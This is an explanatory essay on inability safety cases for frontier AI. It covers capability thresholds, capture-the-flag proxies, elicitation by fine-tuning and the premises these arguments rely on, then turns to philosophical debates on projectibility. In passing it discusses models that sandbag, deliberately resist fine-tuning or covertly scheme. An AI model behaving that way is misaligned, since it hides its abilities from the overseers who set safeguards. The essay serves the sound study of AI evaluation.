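# Projectibility assumptions in dangerous capability thresholds and inability safety cases

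## What are dangerous capability thresholds and inability arguments?

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of hazardous ability at which an AI developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A developer makes an inability argument to show that a model is below such a threshold. It reasons that because the model failed hazardous tasks, or safe stand-ins for them, in testing, it could not cause the harm even if it or its user tried. Developers relied heavily on this reasoning in the first years of such policies. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy.

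The policies cover frontier models, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as general-purpose systems that handle a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced existing systems. Developers have to test these models because they are general. The maker of a chess program knows beforehand what it is for, but a large language model picks up skills that nobody specified as it learns to continue text and then to follow instructions. Its developer discovers many of these skills only by trying the model.

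A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites two studies of roughly the same hazard with quite different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did the work in a real laboratory, and help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a multistage task. Someone who can write a workable protocol may not be able to carry it out, so an evaluator has to decide which of these abilities a test is meant to measure.

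### From a score to a decision

OpenAI's framework, for example, has two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended real systems without human involvement, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a single broad instruction. OpenAI must have robust safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and if a model reaches Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient.

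Testers can't let a model attack a real power grid to find out whether it is Critical, so they use capture-the-flag exercises. In these, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag. The exercises are harmless and easy to score. Suppose a developer gives a new model forty of them, ranging from classroom puzzles to a simulated company network with current defenses. Its experts have judged beforehand that any model over the threshold would solve at least some of the ten hardest. The model solves most of the easy ones and none of those ten, so the developer concludes that it is below the threshold and releases it without the extra safeguards. If the model had solved four of the ten, the developer would have had to delay the release.

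A developer can also act before it has proof of danger. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra, and it paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security controls. It did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until September, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

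Several other documents work in a similar way. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it often (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.0, of February 2026, was a complete rewrite that added published Risk Reports on the company's deployed models; version 3.3, in force since May 26, 2026, changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, and the thresholds above come from version 2, of April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a companion document that relates its practices to Californian and European rules. By August it was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, and Buhl and colleagues group it with the other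 two as a policy that sets capability thresholds and outlines what the developer would do if it reached them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Union's code is a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code.

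### "Cannot", "would not" and "safeguards stop it"

A developer that releases a model because it failed tests for dangerous capabilities is arguing that the model is safe enough to release, even if no one writes the argument down. A safety case is a written argument of this kind. By Buhl and colleagues' definition, it has to set out its reasoning in an organized way, back it with evidence, and show that the system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will operate. Safety cases developed in industries such as energy and transport, where safety had meant following design rules until accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s raised doubts that this was enough. The reader of a safety case presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The developer also has to state the scope of the case, including who can use the model, how they can use it, and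 how long the conclusion holds. Critics object that safety cases give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and almost as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues grant that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

An inability argument can be the whole of a safety case or one part of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published a worked example for cyberattacks, *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*. AISI says the template spells out reasoning that people already rely on, usually without stating it, when they cite capability tests as evidence of safety. The template starts with attack scenarios, such as a non-expert using the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure, and ends with capture-the-flag tasks that represent them. AISI thinks the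 argument is good for systems with low enough ability, but that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold.

Inability is only one of the grounds on which a developer might call a model safe. The developer might also argue that the model would refuse to do the harmful thing because of its training, or that safeguards would stop the harm, such as filters that remove dangerous answers, monitoring, and limits on access. An attacker who fails to get a working exploit may be unable to tell which of the three was responsible, but each can break in a different way. A clever prompt may get past a refusal, and someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) can run it without the filters. Neither gives the model an ability it lacked, so the developer has much less to guard if the inability claim is true.

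Developers also make inability claims after a model has become dangerous. AISI points out that a developer relying on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the model cannot cause harm of its own accord, which is an inability claim about a harder task.

### What it is to have a capability

Whether a model is unable to do something depends on how "capability" is defined, and a single test result does not settle that. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on repairing models' weak spots, describes a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. It treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the cause may be an ambiguous question, an unstable run, or a grading program that misread the answer.

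Philosophers and cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a given occasion, from competence, which is the underlying ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes when the room is badly lit or he is distracted, but he still has the ability. Similarly, a few solved examples in the prompt, or an instruction to reason step by step, can raise a language model's score on a task without changing the model.

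Success can also be misleading evidence of ability. Kevin might have seen all these vases before and memorized the labels. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a program that picks every word at random. For any question, some run of the program would produce a flawless answer, but nobody would say it knows anything.

Harding and Sharadin's own proposal adapts an old idea about human abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability "just when it would reliably succeed" at the task if it tried. Two parts of the exact version matter for safety testing: the background conditions and the definition of trying. The background conditions are everything that can vary while the model stays the same, such as the wording of the prompt, the software around the model, or how that software picks each next word. Harding and Sharadin leave open whether models have intentions, so they say a model tries to do a task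 when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They suggest a behavioral check. A model that is really adding 23 and 34 will change its answer if 23 becomes 24, and will keep its answer if "what is" becomes "what is the sum of". In the hacking exercises, one could move the flaw to another part of the system and see whether the model's attack follows it, then rename some irrelevant files and see whether the attack stays the same.

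On this analysis, a model has a capability if there is *some* set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. Refusal and filtering therefore differ from inability. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human feedback mostly changes how often a model tries to produce harmful material, not what would happen if it did try. A perfect content filter also masks the ability without removing it, since it blocks exploits that the model could still produce on its own.

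They discuss a case in which a model has been trained so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt an attack. Many people would say that the model has lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One fix from the philosophical literature is to count the model as able only if an action that would succeed is practically available to it. For safety purposes, it seems wiser to keep counting the ability as present, at least where someone might retrain the model, because a small amount of further training easily undoes the effects of human feedback.

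Other definitions of capability can lead to different conclusions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring skills between models, counts a capability as present when average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline. A model that breaks into the simulated network under one prompt in a thousand would lack the capability by this definition but could still have it by Harding and Sharadin's. Average performance is a fair guide to what an ordinary user will see, but an attacker can keep trying prompts until one works. For hazardous tasks, it is therefore better to ask whether the model succeeds under *any* conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* itself distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering the model's internal states can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training, and a low score alone is compatible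 with either.

### Why "cannot" goes beyond the tests

The consequence for inability arguments is a matter of simple logic. Write R(B) for the claim that, under background conditions B, the model reliably succeeds at the task when it tries. Then:

- the model can do the task if and only if R(B) holds for some B;
- the model cannot do the task if and only if R(B) fails for every B.

Suppose the testers in the running example use three prompts and two sets of hacking tools, six combinations in all. If the model reliably solves the hard exercises under any one of them, it has the ability, provided it had not memorized published solutions. If it fails under all six, it might still succeed under a combination the testers did not try, and nobody could list every possible combination. The protocol that Harding and Sharadin draw from their analysis has the same problem. The evaluator runs the tasks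 under "several" sets of background conditions, and the verdict is inability if no set exists that produces reliable success. Testing several sets can be enough to establish ability, but it does not rule out success under the sets that no one ran.

Under the protocol, the evaluator discards any output on which the model was not trying, because a refusal does not show what an attempt would have achieved. If eight of ten failures were refusals, only two count. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when few outputs remain.

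A developer can narrow an inability claim by stating its scope. Harding and Sharadin allow for abilities relative to a deployment. If the company controls the tools and settings and the user controls only the prompt, "cannot" has to cover only the prompts that users might send. That set is smaller but still far larger than any test, and it is the right set only while the company keeps control of the tools and settings. The claim also has to cover what users can do with the model's help. An inexperienced programmer may be able to write malware with a model that could not write it alone, and Harding and Sharadin leave the relation between the model's ability and the assisted user's ability to separate work.

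### Two projections

In philosophy, to project a pattern is to extend it from observed cases to unobserved ones. A generalization is projectible if its observed instances give us reason to expect it will hold in unobserved cases. Inability arguments rely on two such projections.

One inference in an inability argument is from test results to deployment. The developer saw the model fail the ten hardest exercises under a handful of conditions over a few weeks, and concludes that it will also fail at real attacks when users have their own tools and much more time.

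The other extends findings about one model to its successors. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so even a lightly retrained version is strictly a new, untested model. Developers cannot repeat every test after each small change, so they have to assume that some findings carry over. The example safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch makes this assumption explicit. It allows for a year of better prompting and software and for some further training, after which the developer must write a new case. Capabilities can change a lot within a year. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold.

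## What steps lead from failed tests to the claim that a model is unable to cause harm?

To conclude from failed hacking exercises that a model could not carry out a real attack, a developer needs several more premises. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out most of them. It compares an inability argument to saying that a potential diamond thief is an infant, who could not steal the diamond even if nobody guarded it. The argument therefore has to hold for a model without restrictions, such as one whose weights anyone can download.

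Clymer and colleagues begin with a red team, a group that plays the attacker and lists strategies by which users or the AI itself could cause the harm. The developer then defends five subclaims. Arranged to run from the test result to the conclusion, and with a sixth premise for later models, they give this argument about a model M:

1. *Result.* M failed the proxy tasks (safe stand-ins for the hazardous ones) in every test the developer ran, including tests after fine-tuning.
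2. *Elicitation.* If M could do the proxy tasks, it would have passed at least one of those tests.
3. *Proxies.* If M cannot do the proxy tasks, it cannot carry out any strategy on the red team's list, and nobody can carry one out with its help.
4. *Strategies.* If every listed strategy is out of reach, so is every other way of causing the harm with M.
5. *Persistence.* If M cannot cause the harm now, it will remain unable to for as long as it is deployed, whatever it learns and whatever users add to it.
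6. *Successors.* If M lacks even the lesser abilities that come before the hazardous one, no model built before the next round of tests will have the hazardous one.

Result and Elicitation together imply that M cannot do the proxy tasks. Adding Proxies and Strategies implies that M cannot cause the harm today, and Persistence extends this conclusion to the whole deployment. Successors supports a separate conclusion about untested models. To use it, the developer has to show that M lacks the lesser abilities, called precursor capabilities, by the same reasoning but with easier proxy tasks.

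Clymer and colleagues word two of the premises differently. They apply Persistence only to the proxy tasks. Applying it to the harm itself also covers attacks invented after release. In place of Strategies, they ask that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with users and AI systems at finding ways to cause harm. A competitive red team is good evidence for Strategies but does not guarantee it, because two equally skilled teams can find different attacks.

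### Defending the premises

Result mentions fine-tuning because a model that fails a test might pass with the right prompt. Red teamers do the proxy tasks themselves, record what they did, and train the model on the recordings. If the model still fails, Clymer and colleagues count this as strong evidence of inability. They give less weight to failure after reinforcement learning, because that method strengthens behavior that earns a reward and teaches a model little if it never succeeds.

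Fine-tuning can still fail to bring out a model's full ability. The training process may go wrong, or the red team may have recorded too few examples, or examples that are too similar. A sufficiently advanced system might deliberately resist the training. The model may also be able to do the task, but not in the way the humans did it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that solves hard physics problems best by writing simulations. If testers fine-tune it on mathematical derivations, it will try simulations less often, and its score may understate what it can do. Clymer and colleagues say the assumptions behind this use of fine-tuning are not well understood.

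For Proxies, a developer might choose a set of questions about bioweapons, with a pass mark of 50%, to stand in for a chatbot that gives terrorists detailed instructions. Opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, could stand in for an AI that earns enough money to support itself and copies itself across the internet. An AI might earn money in some other way, so failing to open the account would not show much by itself.

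Clymer and colleagues admit that the red team's list will never be complete. They are especially worried about scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and check its work. A red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for a task, and someone may build better scaffolding after release. Their remedy is a margin of safety. The developer tests easier versions of the hazardous task to find the hardest one the model can do. If the model can only spot a simple bug, and the hazard is a complete attack on a defended network, a moderate error in Elicitation or Strategies does not matter much. The remedy works only if the scale of difficulty is right for the model as well as for people.

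Whether the inability lasts depends on how the developer releases the model. Clymer and colleagues describe a system that can't develop a biological weapon when released, but keeps learning from hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out the missing steps. A developer that keeps the weights secure can watch for this and withdraw the model. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw them, and anyone can train the model further.

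Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong evidence that developers can gather now, but expect them to stop working as AI improves. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. OpenAI's finding that Astra met the company's Critical threshold is an example, because developers can't argue that a model is unable to cause harm once it passes the tests.

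### One branch of the cyber template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) gives the full version of AISI's template for cyberattacks. It uses a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence, in which a tree of claims runs from a general one at the top down to specific ones that test data can support directly. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and substitution replaces a claim with an easier-to-check claim about something similar. Each step relies on a side-claim, for instance that the parts cover everything or that the two things are similar enough. The template also marks defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence for it.

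The cyber tree starts from the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split this into conventional attacks, which use techniques already observed, and novel ones. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks they rely on other evidence: the developer watches for new attacks, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the system offline in an emergency. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the template puts this evidence directly under the claim that the system "poses no risk" of novel attacks, with no argument to connect them. The objection seems right, because an emergency plan may limit the damage from a new attack but does not make the model unable to help with one. Goemans and colleagues themselves note that the harm might happen faster than the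 developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a product down.

The conventional branch is closer to the six premises. It starts with a risk model, which combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the branch Goemans and colleagues work out, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. This person tries to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. The developer must show that the AI system could not raise the attacker to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience.

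Goemans and colleagues replace real attacks on such targets with two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. A task in the first set might be to identify the file that contains a flaw and then the faulty code. Ideally, the pass mark would be based on how people at each level of skill do on the exercises. If, for example, apprentices with internet access solve 12 of 30 flaw-finding tasks on average and non-experts solve 4, the developer needs evidence that the model solves no more than 12.

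The developer also has to choose the test setting. Volunteers can do the exercises with a chatbot, or the model can work as an agent, with or without a human who gives it hints and adjusts its software. Goemans and colleagues work through the case of an agent with a human helper. If the agent solves 7 of the 30 tasks, the developer can make the claim at the bottom of the tree, that the system did not beat the apprentice's score on these exercises in this setting. A second reviewer can check the result for errors.

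To get from this score to a claim about ability, the developer has to show that the testers did not underestimate the model. Goemans and colleagues consider whether the testers tried less hard than the attacker would, and whether the model was sandbagging. How hard the testers must try depends on the attacker in the risk model. If the attacker is skilled, the testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain. Even then, they may miss improvements that attackers keep secret, such as a state fine-tuning the model on a private database of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues suggest allowing for this with conservative thresholds. In the example, the developer could act when the model solves 9 tasks instead of waiting for 12.

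The developer also has to defend the exercises themselves, arguing from experiments or expert opinion that they predict success against real infrastructure and that the pass mark separates the levels of skill correctly. Goemans and colleagues warn that testers under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly on, and that adding up scores can conceal what someone could do by combining skills. All this work covers one set of exercises, in one setting, for one risk model. The developer has to repeat it for the set on exploiting flaws, the other settings, and the other risk models.

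Goemans and colleagues give no evidence for three claims of completeness. The first, that conventional and novel attacks together make up all attacks, is true by definition. The second is that they have identified everything relevant about the proxy tasks, and the third is that low effort and sandbagging are the only important sources of underestimation. Because the last two are not true by definition, the lack of evidence for them leaves two gaps in the argument.

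### Deduction, induction and unstated projections

In a deductive step the premises guarantee the conclusion, while in an inductive step they only make it credible. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to the cyber template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They recommend writing down the side-claim, or warrant, that would make a step deductive, so that reviewers can see what they have to doubt. The if-then premises in the numbered argument are warrants of this kind. They make every step deductive, so the only uncertainty is whether the premises are true.

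Only Result follows more or less directly from the evidence. Barrett and colleagues suggest that, given a reviewed test score, one can assign a probability of 1 to the matching claim in the template. The other premises need inductive support, and each projects from observed cases to unobserved ones. Elicitation projects from the conditions the testers tried to all others, Proxies from exercises to attacks, Strategies from known attacks to unknown ones, and Persistence and Successors from the present to the future.

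The template states some of these projections as side-claims, but others are easy to miss. Goemans and colleagues define proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the hazardous ability. Any such correlation comes from people or models already studied, and the developer has to assume that it also holds for the new model. Even if it does, a correlation doesn't show that a model which fails the proxy tasks cannot carry out the attack, which is what Proxies requires.

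The pass mark involves a similar assumption. A person who solves 12 tasks probably has an apprentice's general skill. A language model, however, could be excellent at reading code but poor at operating the software in the exercise. It might then solve only 7 tasks and still be a great help to a data analyst who can operate the software.

Goemans and colleagues also advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot carry those out is unlikely to be dangerous in the others. A developer could then support Strategies without a complete list of attacks. But the ranking is based on what is easy for human attackers, and the developer has to assume that the order of difficulty is roughly the same for the model.

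Some inability claims need no projection from failed tests. Balesni and colleagues mention that anyone who knows the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early language model, can conclude without testing that it cannot process audio. A language model's design does not rule out hacking, so developers have to judge that ability from how the model behaves.

Google DeepMind has published an inability safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Stephen Barrett and a different group of colleagues asked how much more likely the test results would be if the model lacked the relevant abilities than if it had them. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model does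 not reliably succeed at the kind of task in the tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities in deployment. They gave no numbers because they thought the necessary estimates were too subjective. They had also set out to find flaws, and they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research.

The reviewers also found a version of Successors in the case. Google DeepMind applied the case to "immediate successors" within four months, but gave no measurable conditions for when it would stop holding. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro likewise assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, so will the models developed before the next regular tests. The reviewers point out that the company will meanwhile be working to improve some of the abilities in question, such as planning and awareness of context,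 because they make a product more useful.

Small doubts about each premise add up. Barrett, Fox and colleagues took a fragment of a cyber case with seven components and found that each needed a probability of about 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%. The same arithmetic applies to premises 1 to 5. If each has a probability of 95%, the probability that all five are true is about 77% if they are independent, and at least 75% in any case:

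0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, and 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75.

This is a minimum for the conclusion, since a model can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness has a false premise. Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely the template's eight defeaters were to hold, using 50 simulated experts that were all instances of the small model GPT-4o-mini. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the defeaters, and 19% for the eighth, that a scheming model could get around fine-tuning. Repeated runs gave similar answers, but copies of one model probably share its mistakes, so these figures are weak evidence about cyber risk.

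### Can developers justify the premises?

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions behind tests of existing models and seven behind forecasts about future ones. For some of these, the paper distinguishes misuse by people from harm by an AI acting on its own. Where it gives a single verdict instead, the table repeats that verdict in both columns.

| Models | Assumption | Premise it supports | Justifiable for misuse? | Justifiable for autonomous AI? |
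|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | Testers have considered every relevant route to harm | Strategies | Perhaps, but hard for attackers with a state's resources | Much harder |
| Existing | A model that fails the proxy tasks will fail the dangerous ones | Proxies | Perhaps, with enough expertise | Unclear how |
| Existing | Testers have brought out the model's ability | Elicitation | Perhaps, if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how |
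| Future | Testers have considered the routes open to the next models | Strategies, for successors | Perhaps, but not yet | Not feasible |
| Future | The proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities | Proxies, for precursors | Perhaps | Unclear how |
| Future | The dangerous capability requires the precursors | Successors | Not at present | Not at present |
| Future | Testers have brought out the precursors | Elicitation, for precursors | Perhaps | Unclear how |
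| Future | The gap between precursor and danger is wide enough to catch the precursor in time | Successors | No | No |
| Future | Evaluators track everything that increases capability | Successors | Perhaps, if developers report honestly | Perhaps, if developers report honestly |
| Future | Forecasts of capability are accurate | Successors | Not yet, for lack of a track record | Not yet, for lack of a track record |

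Persistence has no separate row because Barnett and Thiergart treat better tools and further training as part of elicitation. On their view, testers should already have used every such improvement, which is a demanding requirement if some of the improvements do not exist yet.

In a follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why they are more hopeful about ruling out misuse. Testers only have to be better than attackers at finding what a model can do, and don't have to find everything. A developer can give its testers an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune it. The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could meet this standard in principle, at least against amateurs, but that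 current tests fall short of it.

With an autonomous AI, testers have no human attacker to compare themselves with, and the system might use abilities that they failed to elicit. Fine-tuning does little to elicit superhuman abilities, because nobody can supply examples of a type of attack that humans have not discovered. A system that narrowly fails at every component of a task might also learn what it lacks while doing the task. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Two international research agendas take a similar view. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behavior found in testing as only a lower bound on the worst possible harm.

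The objection that failed tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities is correct if an upper bound means a proof. An inability argument does not need proof, because a developer only needs good reason to think that a capable model would have passed. A model that cannot solve classroom puzzles after months of serious effort by testers probably could not attack a power grid. The objection is stronger when a model's results are close to the threshold, or when the testers made little effort.

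### Write the argument down, or stop?

Goemans and colleagues accept that some claims in their template could be false, and they do not say that it proves a system safe. They argue that a written argument is more rigorous than the unstated one developers already rely on, and that it helps people see where they disagree. For example, a reviewer who distrusts the 12-task pass mark can challenge it, but could not if the developer published only a score and a decision.

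Barnett and Thiergart also want developers to put their assumptions in writing and outside experts to review them. They think regulators should be able to halt development if a developer cannot justify its assumptions, even if no test result is alarming. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold with "very high probability". This fits the usual burden of proof for a safety case. But by their own account, nobody can yet justify the assumptions about precursors, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to stop work on high-risk systems at once. The regulator would also need to know which systems are high-risk, and capability tests are one of the main ways to find out.

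The disagreement is therefore about what to do when a premise has been stated but nobody can support it. If the concern is misuse by unskilled people and the model's weights are secure, the case for continuing is fairly good, because the relevant premises can be tested and a safety margin can make up for some errors. For autonomous AI, writing the premises down shows which ones lack support but does not provide it, and a developer that continues anyway accepts a risk it has not measured.

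Feakins and colleagues think that both the template and the work it builds on look for evidence too late. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. AI developers are in a worse position than aircraft engineers because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, they do not build in specific capabilities. But they do make some relevant choices, such as the training changes Feakins and colleagues mention that limit a model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If a developer can show that such a change worked, it has a reason to expect the model to keep failing, other than the number of times the model has already failed.

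## When do observed cases support a claim about unobserved ones?

Apart from the test result, every premise of an inability argument projects from observed cases to unobserved ones. Some projections are much better than others. If a few pieces of copper conduct electricity, the next piece probably will too, but if the first three men in a room turn out to be third sons, that is no reason to think the fourth is. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what explains this difference.

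### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that counting observations cannot settle when observed cases support a claim about unobserved ones. Call an object "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before 2050. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, those first dug up in 2051 will be blue. Nobody expects that, and the problem is to explain why the observations support the first claim but not the second.

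Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" for being an artificial predicate with two parts, because whether "grue" or "green" is the simple one depends on which words one starts with. "Bleen" applies to things that are blue if first observed before 2050, and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" in two parts, as grue if first observed before 2050 and bleen otherwise.

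Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have often projected "green" successfully and have never projected "grue", so we should prefer "green" when the two conflict. Loewer (2009) points out in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* that this makes projectibility relative to a community of scientists and its history. Entrenchment describes good practice fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the practice works. It also doesn't help us notice when a familiar word covers two different things, as "jade" does.

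### Jade

Jaegwon Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, contrasts projectible generalizations with ones like "all the coins in my pocket are copper". Checking every coin can establish this, but finding that some are copper gives no reason to expect that the rest are.

The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Kim imagines that people have observed millions of samples of jade, all of them green, and regard "jade is green" as a well-confirmed law. They then check the records and find that every sample was jadeite. Each sample is still a positive instance of "jade is green", because it is a piece of green jade, but none of them is evidence about nephrite. Kim concludes that "jade is green" is really two claims, one about each mineral, and that the observers have strong evidence only for the claim about jadeite.

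Suppose a geologist who has never seen jade gives each of its two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, a 50% chance of being green, and treats the color of one as independent of the color of the other. She then examines many samples of jadeite, and all are green. Her estimate for nephrite is still 50%, because she assumed that the color of jadeite is no evidence about the color of nephrite.

| | Jadeite is green | Nephrite is green | All jade is green |
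|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| After | about 100% | 50% | about 50% |

The generalization about jade has become twice as probable, but only because the samples support the half about jadeite. Another million samples of jadeite would not raise its probability above 50%. The samples are still a good guide to the next piece of jade from the same mine, which is probably jadeite too, but not to a piece of nephrite from somewhere else.

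Kim also has a general argument. If we could project over any "F or H" we liked, we could confirm almost anything:

1. Observers see many Fs, all of them G, and this strongly confirms "all Fs are G".
2. Every F is also an "F or H", whatever H is. The same observations are therefore positive instances of "everything that is F or H is G".
3. If "F or H" is projectible, the observations strongly confirm that generalization too.
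4. "Everything that is F or H is G" implies "all Hs are G".
5. Anything that follows from a well-confirmed statement is itself well confirmed.
6. The observations therefore strongly confirm "all Hs are G", although nobody has looked at an H.

Block (1996) gives a medical example in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. Suppose doctors have records of 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, and ibuprofen helped them all. Each of these people also belongs to the category "has arthritis or lupus". If that category were projectible, the records would be good evidence that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, even though they contain no data on lupus.

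The mistake in the argument is treating "arthritis or lupus" as projectible. Rejecting step 5 instead would be harder to justify. Philosophers do dispute a similar principle, that evidence for a statement is also evidence for whatever it implies. The geologist's samples are a counterexample to that principle, since they made "all jade is green" more probable but did nothing for "nephrite is green", which follows from it. Step 5 is safer because it concerns only statements that are already well confirmed. If that means highly probable, step 5 follows from the laws of probability, since a statement can never be more probable than something it implies.

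A critic could object that the same argument works against any law. "All emeralds are green" also divides into two claims, one about African emeralds and one about non-African emeralds, and perhaps all our samples came from Africa. Kim replies that a description containing "or" can still pick out a single kind if the things it covers are similar in the way that projection requires. African and non-African emeralds are similar in this way, but jadeite and nephrite are not, so Kim calls a mixture of the two heterogeneous.

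This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend on a prior judgment about which differences matter. Kim defines two kinds as heterogeneous when their disjunction is not itself a kind, but that definition alone doesn't help decide a new case. For minerals, he relies on background science, which shows that many visible properties depend on microscopic structure. A difference in structure is therefore a reason to doubt that a visible property will carry over, whereas a difference in continent is not.

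### From jade to pain

Kim used jade to challenge a popular view about sciences such as psychology and economics. Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, had argued that these sciences find laws about things that have little in common physically. His example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives good money out of circulation. People have paid with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed checks. Fodor wrote that a physical description covering all of these would be "wildly disjunctive", but he thought this made no difference to whether Gresham's law was true or how well the evidence supported it.

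Philosophers call this multiple realization: different underlying mechanisms, the realizers, produce the same higher-level property. In the usual example, one type of brain state may produce pain in people and another in reptiles, and something else might produce it in Martians. Fodor concluded that psychology cannot be reduced to neuroscience, because a mixed list of brain states is not a scientific kind, even if each item on it is. He argued that joining two laws need not make a third. In his example, sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates and friction produces heat, but there is no law that "sunlight on green plants or friction" produces "carbohydrates or heat".

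Kim accepts that such lists are not kinds and uses this against Fodor. Suppose that the human, reptilian and Martian states are the only ones that can produce pain. Then, by the laws of nature, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the three. Kim asks why pain should support projection if the list is too mixed to do so, since calling the states "pain" does not make them more alike.

Kim considers a possible law that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Suppose psychologists have confirmed it thoroughly in humans. On the usual view of multiple realization, which Fodor shares, the law holds in humans because of how the human brain works. Martians have a different mechanism, so he sees no reason to expect the law to hold for them.

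Kim's alternative is to project only within groups that share a mechanism. There can be a theory of human pain and a theory of reptilian pain, but no theory of pain in general. Kim admits that the mechanism may vary between people, or change in one person after an injury, and says a science of human psychology is possible only because people happen not to differ too much. Kim (2012), in *Against Laws in the Special Sciences*, later argued that only fundamental physics has laws, though he did not think this made the other sciences any less scientific.

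### Can we ignore the mechanism?

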